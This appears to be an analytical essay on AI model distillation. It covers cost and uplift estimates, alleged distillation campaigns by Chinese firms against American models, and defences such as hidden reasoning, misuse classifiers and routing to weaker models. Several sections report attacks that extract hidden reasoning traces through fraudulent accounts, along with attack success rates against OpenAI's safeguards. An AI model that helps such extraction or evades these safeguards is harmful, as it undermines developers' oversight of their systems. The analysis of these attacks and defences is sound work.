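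Epoch AI's next example was Olmo 3, an open model from the American research institute Ai2. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so this could mean a nearly sixfold reduction in compute. Epoch AI treats the sixfold figure as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because other parts of Olmo 3's training may account for much of the improvement. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from frontier models. The Olmo teachers were a mix of open and closed models, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic* by Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models.

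Epoch AI describes OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled from the company's full-size ones and, judging by their speed, thinks they could plausibly have several times fewer parameters. Yet people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Speed is weak evidence of size, because it also depends on hardware and software. The preference rate may understate the gap in ability if people asked questions that were easy for both models. Epoch AI also notes that the mini models do quite a bit worse on some other tests, particularly those that require a lot of factual recall.

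These examples measure savings in pre-training compute, training tokens and parameters, which can't be converted exactly into one another. None of them isolates the effect of distillation by training the same model with and without a teacher. "Several-fold" is therefore a judgement about what the evidence has in common. If the true saving were fourfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be in the same position as a developer with two fifths of the leader's compute and no teacher, which is still a disadvantage but a much smaller one.

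The estimate also leaves out the compute that went into the teacher, which an outsider can ignore but the teacher's owner cannot.

Some forms of distillation are hard for an outsider to use. Epoch AI points out that when Meta distilled Llama 4 models from a teacher still in training, the students were trained on as much data as the teacher. An outsider would find it very difficult to collect that much data through customer accounts.

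### Larger savings on narrow skills

The saving can be much bigger if a follower needs only one skill. Lu (2025) observes in *On-Policy Distillation* that smaller models with stronger training in a subject often outperform larger general models in that subject.

In a recent example involving agents, *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained a student model, Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, on the visible outputs of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, and the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's API returns. The student's success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks carried out through simulated apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software.

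These are large gains for such a small model, although it still failed half of the first test and nearly three quarters of the second. The student got better at choosing which steps to take when it has tools. The results don't show whether it improved at other tasks, such as explaining a legal judgment.

A second comparison in the same work suggests that narrow training can partly make up for size. The researchers used an open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, to train both Qwen3-4B and the eight times larger Qwen3-32B on the teacher's actions alone. The smaller student's score on AppWorld rose from 7% to 18%, and the larger student's rose from 12% to 25%. The trained smaller model therefore beat the untrained larger one, but it still scored below the larger model trained the same way.

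### What the hidden reasoning adds

Customers can see the summaries and actions that Kopiczko and colleagues used, but not the teacher's full reasoning trace. OpenAI studied how much more a student learns from the exact trace and described the results in November 2026. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. Some runs used only what a user normally sees, including a summary of the reasoning, and others used the teacher's exact traces. The teacher's tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, as Okdiario reports in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

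After supervised fine-tuning, the students trained on exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. After that, according to Okdiario, the students with exact traces stayed ahead only when they could use the largest amount of computation tested, and with less they fell behind the others. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this is the inference budget, the computation a model uses to answer rather than to train. Neither outlet gives scores, so we can't tell how much difference the exact traces made.

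The reversal may occur because students copy the length of their teacher's reasoning along with its content. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) notes that long traces encourage verbose students. A student that has learned to explore many possibilities before answering will do badly if it runs out of budget halfway, whereas one trained on short summaries may already have finished. With a large enough budget, the extra exploration could help. OpenAI's reported results fit this explanation but do not establish it.

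OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results support this for student models that have only been fine-tuned, and for those that have also had reinforcement learning if the user can spend heavily on running them. The support is weaker if the user runs the model on a small budget after reinforcement learning. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its traces private, and no outside group has repeated the study.

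The reported comparison is between two kinds of student, so it doesn't measure what fraction of the teacher's ability either one acquired. The visible material can still be good training data, since the students in the Kopiczko experiment made their large gains without any hidden reasoning.

### What the training data costs

Distillation can be very cheap if one counts only the teacher's output. R1's 800,000 solutions averaged around 5,000 tokens each, by Epoch AI's reckoning, or about 4 billion tokens altogether. DeepSeek owned the teacher, but a customer would have to buy the text. At an assumed price of $50 per million output tokens, the bill would be:

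4,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $50 = $200,000

Epoch AI thinks one company may have collected 100 billion tokens from a closed model. At the same price of $50 per million tokens, that many would cost $5 million. If the teacher model's price were a tenth as high, the costs would fall from $200,000 to $20,000 and from $5 million to $500,000.

Training the student on the data also takes little compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. One pass of a 32-billion-parameter student over 4 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, roughly 5,000 times as many.

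But these figures leave out most of what a developer needs, because the student has to be a capable language model before distillation starts. Google DeepMind trained Gemma 3 27B, which is close in size to the largest Qwen student, on 14 trillion tokens, 3,500 times as many as the R1 dataset contains. DeepSeek could skip this initial training for its students because Alibaba and Meta had already paid for it and released the weights. A follower can do the same if it is willing to build on the open models available.

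The prompts also cost money. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting prompts is now often the hardest part, especially when each one needs a carefully designed environment for an agent to work in. A good environment might include a copy of a software project, tools to change it and tests to judge the result, none of which a developer gets by buying more answers from the teacher.

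Filtering raises the price of a dataset because the buyer also pays for the answers that are discarded. DeepSeek kept only the 800,000 solutions that passed its checks. If only one attempt in four had passed, a customer paying $50 per million tokens would have spent $800,000 to get the same dataset. Customers of closed models also commonly pay for hidden reasoning tokens that they don't receive.

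Developers can shorten the traces after collecting them. Griot and colleagues collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open teachers and had other models compress them to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length. This cut the number of training tokens to between 12% and 30% of the original number. At those rates, the R1 dataset would shrink from 4 billion tokens to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 billion. The teacher still has to write the full traces first, so compression reduces only the work of training the student.

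The $200,000 is best understood as the price of one part of the work. For many developers, the largest part it leaves out is probably reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's small student models had none, but a follower that wants to compete with leading models will need a lot of it, along with the staff and equipment to run it.

### Distillation as a start for reinforcement learning

Lambert thinks people overestimate how much distillation contributes. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, had claimed that developers distil during reinforcement learning and that the practice was becoming more important to performance. Lambert replied that Chinese developers were not using the strongest American models in that way. He argued that having such a model grade a student's attempts would be too expensive, and that the grades are too unreliable to improve the student much. He acknowledged Anthropic's report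 that DeepSeek and others had used its models in something resembling a reinforcement learning process, but thought the number of samples was very small.

Lambert thinks distillation matters mainly in fine-tuning and mid-training, where it introduces a skill the student model lacks. His example is CritPt, a test of physics research problems on which American companies are far ahead. A company that is behind could collect suitable problems, get answers from a frontier model, and use them to give its student a first grasp of the subject. It would then have to produce and filter more examples and do extensive reinforcement learning before its model came close to the best Chinese ones, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Lambert expects distillation's share of final performance to keep falling as developers devote more effort to these later stages.

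*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) partly tests this argument. The researchers trained models from several families on the same mathematics questions, using either reinforcement learning or distillation, which here meant fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave higher average accuracy across three mathematics tests for all but one of the models. The researchers also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and this combination beat either method alone.

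Their explanation relies on a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it can do little with a problem until the student solves it occasionally. A student that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If distillation raises its success rate to 10%, that chance becomes 57%. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation improved pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) more than reinforcement learning did for large k, while reinforcement learning was better at raising accuracy on a single attempt. Distillation spreads the student's probability over more possible solutions, including some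 bad ones, and reinforcement learning then concentrates it on those that work.

These experiments strongly support Lambert's view that distillation starts a skill and reinforcement learning develops it. The distilled students still finished ahead after both groups had gone through reinforcement learning. This counts against a stronger conclusion some readers might draw from his argument, that distillation no longer matters once a developer does enough reinforcement learning.

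It is harder to test whether the share is falling. Javaheri and colleagues did not measure how the benefit changed as they increased reinforcement learning, and their combined experiments covered only small models and mathematics. The share is also hard to define when one stage depends on another. If a student could never solve a certain kind of problem without a teacher's examples, and later solves 80% of them after reinforcement learning, both stages were necessary and there is no natural way to divide the credit. Distillation could therefore account for a small part of the measured gain and still save a follower months of work.

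Lambert also argues that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Olmo and OpenThoughts, two projects that publish their training data, have found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and often a smaller, unexpected model works best. Researchers have discussed a related problem, the capacity gap, in which a student learns poorly from a teacher that is far more capable.

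An experiment in finance gives him some support. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found that a model trained on its own outputs scored the same as one taught by a more advanced Chinese model. If that result is right, the more advanced teacher's extra ability added nothing measurable. The evidence is modest because the result covers one subject and the researchers work for CTGT, a company that sells AI for finance.

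On AppWorld, however, access to a closed model seems to have been useful. When Kopiczko and colleagues used short summaries of the teacher's reasoning, their 4-billion-parameter student reached 35% with the open Qwen teacher and 48% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The summaries came from different sources for the two teachers, so the stronger teacher may not account for the whole 13-point difference. The experiment also weakens another of Lambert's claims, that data without the reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on.

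The best choice of teacher probably depends on the skill. If the student model already succeeds fairly often in a subject, its own filtered attempts may teach it as well as another model's examples would. If it nearly always fails, it needs examples from a model that succeeds, and on the hardest tasks only frontier models may do so. Lambert's physics example is a case where the student nearly always fails, so even his account leaves a role for the strongest teachers.

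### What it means to reproduce the previous level

Doubts about distilled models go back to 2023, when many developers fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley tested such models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters at first judged the imitations competitive with ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the imitations had copied ChatGPT's style but, on tasks that the training data did not cover well, had closed little or none of the gap between the original small models and ChatGPT.

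The Berkeley group used at most 150 million tokens, while DeepSeek later used about 27 times as many. Developers now also train on full solutions that a program can check, which give the student a method to follow as well as a style of answering. They start from better base models and can add reinforcement learning afterwards. But the central finding still largely holds, because a student improves most on the kinds of task in its training data.

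A smaller model can acquire a good deal of its teacher's skill in mathematics or programming without becoming a general substitute for it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that adversarial distillation can allow malicious actors to "replicate core model capabilities". The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, states that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in smaller systems. These descriptions can be reconciled because most people would count mathematics and programming as core capabilities.

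For a single skill with many checkable examples, a student of about 4 to 14 billion parameters may reach the previous level, and sometimes come close to its teacher. The R1 students with 7 billion parameters or more did this on MATH. Their AIME scores show that the MATH result is a weaker guide to performance on harder problems in the same subject.

The evidence suggests that reasoning across several subjects takes a larger student. The 14-billion-parameter R1 student scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, the same score Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a flagship of the generation before R1. On MATH, the student scored 93.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.5%. Differences in how the two companies ran the tests could account for a few points, and the student had the benefit of long reasoning. Even so, it is fair to say that the student reaches the previous generation's level in mathematics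 and scientific reasoning.

The claim is much harder to defend for broad ability that includes factual knowledge, where Gemma 3 27B fell well short of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Students that came close to their teachers over a wide range of uses, such as OpenAI's mini models, are probably only a few times smaller. Epoch AI's author would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad set of capabilities.

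## Distillation by outsiders: the reported campaigns

American developers say that competitors, most of them Chinese, have distilled their models without permission. Such an accusation can include up to three claims: that a competitor queried the model, that it used the answers in training, and that its own model improved as a result, which is often called uplift. Each claim needs different evidence. A closed model's owner can see the queries but not the training, which takes place on the competitor's computers. Measuring uplift requires comparing the trained model with one that wasn't trained on the answers.

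### The accusations up to February 2026

The first accusations concerned DeepSeek. In 2024, security researchers at Microsoft saw people allegedly affiliated with the company extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, went beyond Microsoft's observation of access and said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

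Three American companies made new accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

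The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. It linked over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, mainly on reasoning and grading answers. It linked over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, on agents, programming and computer vision, and over 13 million to MiniMax, on programming and tool use.

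Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so it had to work out who was behind the accounts. It said it had identified them with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, with some corroboration from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the queries with the company's public product plans.

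If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is good evidence of access, but outsiders cannot check the description. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from an American policy group that wants to protect the country's lead in AI, treats the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also had a policy interest, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them.

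The three campaigns differed greatly in size. Suppose each exchange contained 1,000 tokens of output, a round number used only for comparison. DeepSeek would then have collected 150 million tokens, about as many as the Berkeley group used for its weak imitations of ChatGPT in 2023. MiniMax would have collected 13 billion, more than three times as many as DeepSeek used to train R1's students. DeepSeek's smaller set could still have been valuable if its examples were well chosen.

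### MiniMax's switch to a new model

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The speed of this switch is the most informative detail in these reports about the timing of releases. A company that can switch this quickly already has its accounts, prompts and software in place, so the release date largely determines when it can start collecting answers from a new model. If Anthropic had held the model back for another three months, MiniMax would probably have started collecting that model's answers about three months later, though it could have used other models in the meantime.

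Anthropic's account doesn't show how soon MiniMax had a better model as a result. MiniMax still needed to collect enough answers, filter them and train on them, and Anthropic gives no dates for these steps. It also doesn't name the new Claude model or say how large the daily traffic was. MiniMax left slightly more than half its traffic on the older models, perhaps because they were cheaper or good enough for some tasks. This is a single case, and only Anthropic could see the traffic.

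Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that every distillation attack the company had found since February was aimed at a generally available model. The company had seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public could not use. This also fits the idea that a restricted release prevents access, although Anthropic can report only the attempts it noticed.

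### The larger campaigns of spring and summer

In April 2026 the White House published a memo by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to ASIS International, Kratsios accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale effort to distil American models through tens of thousands of accounts.

Anthropic next accused Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models. According to SCSP, Anthropic said in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. SCSP also mentions that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips. In September Anthropic gave a figure of 151 million exchanges between May and July, and called this the largest distillation attack it had ever measured. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

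The September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals, and assume that "between May and July" means all 92 days:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
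| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's daily average in July was nearly six times the total that Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase, since Anthropic had spent the months in between looking for this kind of traffic.

The totals also cover several kinds of activity. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these conversations for training, but those it did not save could not have been used for training. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training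 infrastructure. The number of training examples is therefore at most the number of exchanges, and may be much lower.

A company can also obtain a model's answers without querying it. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also believes that MiniMax set up a service reselling access to American models to collect its customers' conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct attacks. Once a model has many users, some of its output will reach companies whose accounts the developer would have closed.

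When one teacher model becomes less useful, a follower may switch to another near the frontier, as Zhipu did. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to get cybersecurity training data from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu gave up. It then turned to another American developer's leading model and used an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers.

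### The joint advisory and China's reply

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint advisory on distillation. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers of using millions of queries since late 2024 to extract billions of tokens from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies said this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

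The agencies' advisory also claimed that companies that distil American models on an industrial scale develop their own models much faster and spend less on training them. Intelligence agencies may have sources that a model's owner lacks, such as informants or intercepted messages. But if the agencies relied on reports from the models' owners, the advisory does not independently confirm those reports.

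China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to a Reuters report cited by ITPro. A foreign ministry spokesperson asked Washington to stop making false accusations. China also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale reports. These government replies addressed the accusations as a whole and don't explain, for example, why accounts that Anthropic had traced to DeepSeek's researchers were querying Claude.

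### Kimi K3 and OpenAI's reports

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied that month that it had created the model by distillation, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to judge whether OpenAI's models had been involved.

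On September 30, OpenAI described a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. The activity began at a low volume on July 1. On July 24 and 25, the company saw 16,000 requests with the same extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users, and it later found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the cluster by July 28. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the company attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot but was not sure that all the operators were working together.

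OpenAI published less to support its attribution than Anthropic had in February. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI did not say how many of the requests succeeded, which models they targeted, or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. OpenAI called the activity "consistent with" adversarial distillation, which is weaker than claiming that someone had trained a model on the results.

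Tom's Hardware reports that in early July, independent security researchers showed this kind of extraction was possible by recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses, and the researchers could no longer recover the reasoning after the companies acknowledged their findings. This supports OpenAI's account of what the operators were attempting, but not of who they were.

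Business Today suggests that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to develop Kimi K3, but this campaign probably came too late to be the source. The large bursts of requests came eight and nine days after Moonshot released the model. Only the low-volume activity from July 1 onwards came early enough, and by then the model must have been nearly finished. The amount of data was also small. If all 16,000 requests had succeeded and each had produced a trace of 5,000 tokens, the average for R1, the total would have been 80 million tokens, or 2% of the data used to train R1's students. Moonshot could have used OpenAI's models earlier without OpenAI noticing, or wanted the July data for a later model.

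Claude is a more plausible teacher for Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 37 days before Moonshot released K3. That is far too short a time to plan and pre-train a frontier model, so most of K3's ability can't have come from Fable 5. Moonshot may still have had time to add training data near the end of training. At its average rate of 250,000 exchanges a day, it could have collected about 9 million in 37 days, more than ten times the number of solutions DeepSeek used for R1's students.

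However, Anthropic says that the campaigns it found after February targeted its Opus models, and that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That case appears to be Zhipu's failed attempt on Fable. There is therefore fairly strong published evidence that Moonshot had access to Opus before it released K3, but weak evidence that it distilled Fable 5.

OpenAI said on November 20 that it had detected several campaigns during the year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, with a marked increase over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable. OpenAI attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek and some to people linked to Moonshot, Okdiario reports. The accounts it acted against may not have obtained anything useful, so these figures measure the scale of the attempts better than the scale of the losses.

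### Distillation by American companies

China's counter-charge has some basis. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Outsiders can check this because Nvidia has published the data it used in the later stages of training, whereas they can't check the accusations against Chinese companies in the same way. Nvidia also didn't need false accounts, because the Chinese models were open.

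American companies have distilled each other's closed models too. During the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI. Musk first replied that AI companies generally distil other AI companies. When asked if that was a yes, he said, "Partly." This is unusually good evidence of distillation because Musk heads the company that did the training. Lambert thinks most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini models to some extent.

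Lambert objects to the term "distillation attack" because distillation is a standard training method throughout the industry. He accepts that some Chinese companies have broken into or misused American services to get data the owners meant to hide, and he thinks the owners should stop them, but he would call that abuse or jailbreaking. The distinction matters for policy because a measure aimed at distillation in general would also affect American academics and small companies.

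Whether a follower has permission to distill a model matters less to the developer deciding when to release it. A competitor in California can learn as much from a new model's answers as one in Beijing. The American competitor may be easier to sue, but it can also open an account without hiding its location.

### Whether the answers were used in training

Queries alone are weak evidence that a company trained a model on the responses. A company might also query a competitor's model to test it, to write ordinary software, or to serve its own customers more cheaply. Anthropic argues that distillation can be recognized by huge numbers of similar prompts concentrated on a few skills that are especially valuable for training. This pattern shows what the operators wanted the data for and makes it likely that they trained on it, but doesn't prove that they did.

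In some of the later cases, Anthropic may have seen the companies' code and training results as well as their prompts. It says that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then start and monitor the training runs. Claude had also helped build Alibaba's training infrastructure, which could explain why Anthropic says specifically that the transcripts Alibaba collected went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic is more cautious about Zhipu, saying only that the company "likely" used the outputs throughout its training process.

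These are Anthropic's statements about its competitors, and it has not published the underlying records. But the detail makes its claims that the companies trained on the outputs more credible than they were in February, at least for Alibaba and SenseTime. A company is unlikely to build software that turns another model's reasoning into training data, run it on millions of exchanges, and then not train on the result.

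It can also be unclear what counts as use. In Interconnects, Lambert describes a developer that uses a GPT model to prepare examples for a small, specialised model that converts documents into clean text. The small model then processes a large collection of documents, and the developer trains another model from scratch on the output. GPT's answers never appear in the final training data, although they influenced how it was made. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT, and there is no agreed answer.

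### How much the models improved

The evidence is weakest on uplift. Anthropic claimed in February that the rapid progress of the three Chinese companies depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gave no measurement. In September it said its own research had found significant uplift in programming, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but again it gave no scores. Just Security, which argues for sanctions against the companies involved, concedes that the uplift from any particular campaign is hard to measure from outside.

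Anthropic's finding is believable, given that Kopiczko and colleagues greatly improved a 4-billion-parameter student using a closed model's visible outputs. But a model like Kimi K3 probably has less to learn from Claude than that student did from its teacher.

According to approximate values that SCSP read from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the gap had grown back to about 9 points. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

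Most of the narrowing therefore took place before or just after late 2024, when the American agencies say the large-scale distillation began. The gap then widened for most of a year while this distillation was supposedly under way. This is hard to reconcile with the view that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers have kept close to the frontier. Distillation may still have had a large effect, because American companies were also improving quickly and the gap might have grown more without it. Some distillation may also have gone unnoticed before late 2024. SCSP warns that the convergence does not establish a cause, and recognises that Chinese engineers have made real advances themselves.

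The accused companies could measure how much the disputed data helped by training the same model with and without it, but they have no reason to publish the result. Anthropic could approximate this test without their help, because it has records of the exchanges and Alibaba has released the weights of earlier Qwen models. It could train one of those models on the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba and publish the scores before and after. The comparison would leave out whatever Alibaba gained or lost in later reinforcement learning, but it would provide a first estimate of the data's effect.

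## Protections short of withholding a model

A developer worried about distillation can still sell access to a new model while trying to make its answers less useful as training data. It needs to withhold the model only if such measures fail or burden ordinary customers so much that delaying release would be better.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show summaries of their models' reasoning and hide the full traces, which are especially useful for training a student model. After the extraction campaign of July 2026, OpenAI strengthened this protection for GPT-6.2 Astra, introduced in November. It trained the model to refuse requests for its reasoning, added classifiers to detect leaks, and restricted how a customer's software can reuse reasoning from earlier requests.

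OpenAI then tested the protection with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. Asianet Newsable gives the results for both kinds of attack:

| What the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier prompt | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If the 16,000 extraction requests of late July had succeeded at the first row's rates, they would have recovered about 8,600 traces from the older model and 32 from the newer one. But these rates are averages over six attacking models, according to Okdiario, and a real operator who found one method that worked would keep using it. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and the test covers only the kinds of attack its automated attackers came up with.

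The test measures how well the trace stays hidden, not how much a student can learn without it. Javaheri and colleagues compared students trained on a teacher's full traces with students whose training data came only from its summaries and answers. After reinforcement learning, both groups had improved by similar amounts. The comparison used an open teacher and a student with 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models. But it broadly agrees with OpenAI's study, in which exact traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning only at the largest inference budget. Hiding the trace probably slows followers who can afford only fine-tuning more than it slows the well-funded companies that American developers worry about most.

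Hiding a model's reasoning also disadvantages customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that they pay for the hidden tokens and need them to trace errors. He argues that the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it can let a faulty process run longer. Customers still see the summary and the agent's actions, but the summary may omit the step where the error began. O'Shei also notes that OpenAI's API now discards later reasoning when a customer edits an earlier message, so the model may have to repeat some of its work.

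A developer could also remove the working from the answer. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested this with a teacher of 14 billion parameters, a student of 7 billion and 10,000 prompts. The student scored 31.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 67.8% when it trained on complete answers. Its programming score hardly changed, probably because a program contains most of the reasoning behind it. A model with this protection would be hard to sell, since a customer who asked for a proof would get only its conclusion.

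### Sending suspicious requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request as part of a distillation attempt, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user sees a notice. Other classifiers trigger the same switch for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. All the classifiers together affect fewer than 5% of sessions, but the announcement gives no separate figure for distillation.

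In effect, Anthropic withholds the new model from suspicious customers and sells it to everyone else. A follower whose requests are flagged can still train on Opus 4.8, so even a perfect classifier would leave that follower in about the same position as if Anthropic had never released Fable 5.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that every common method of collecting reasoning for distillation also has harmless uses, so the classifier will make mistakes. A student and a company building a training set may both ask for a step-by-step solution to a hard physics problem. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is a distillation attempt, and that the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of ordinary sessions. In 100,000 sessions, it would flag 90 distillation attempts and 999 ordinary sessions, so about eleven in twelve flags would be mistakes. At that error rate, most customers could tolerate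 an occasional weaker answer but not an account ban.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that the latest methods have reduced the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. The remaining data could also still be useful to distillers. A 90% cut would have left about 15 million of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, and a 99% cut about 1.5 million. DeepSeek used 800,000 solutions to distill R1 into smaller models, although an exchange with Claude is not necessarily a usable training example.

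Zhipu tried and failed to get cybersecurity data from Fable, which is another sign that the safeguards can work, though the cybersecurity classifier may have contributed more than the distillation classifier. Zhipu switched to another American developer's model, which suggests that one company's safeguards may achieve little while a comparable teacher model is available elsewhere.

#### What the Fable 5 safeguards cost users

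Ordinary users soon noticed the classifiers. The newsletter Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus 4.8 the day after launch (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). The biology classifier presumably made this mistake, and the model answered the same question normally a day later.

The classifiers also require Anthropic to store customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, or for up to two years if it flags a violation. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model for this reason. Anthropic says it will not train new models on the stored data, but some businesses can't let a supplier keep their data at all.

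Independent testing became harder as well. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards redirected to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple average over all tasks, the safeguards redirected about 15% of them, compared with 5% of ordinary sessions. Tests of advanced ability contain many questions about science and security, so evaluators probably trigger the safeguards more often than most customers do.

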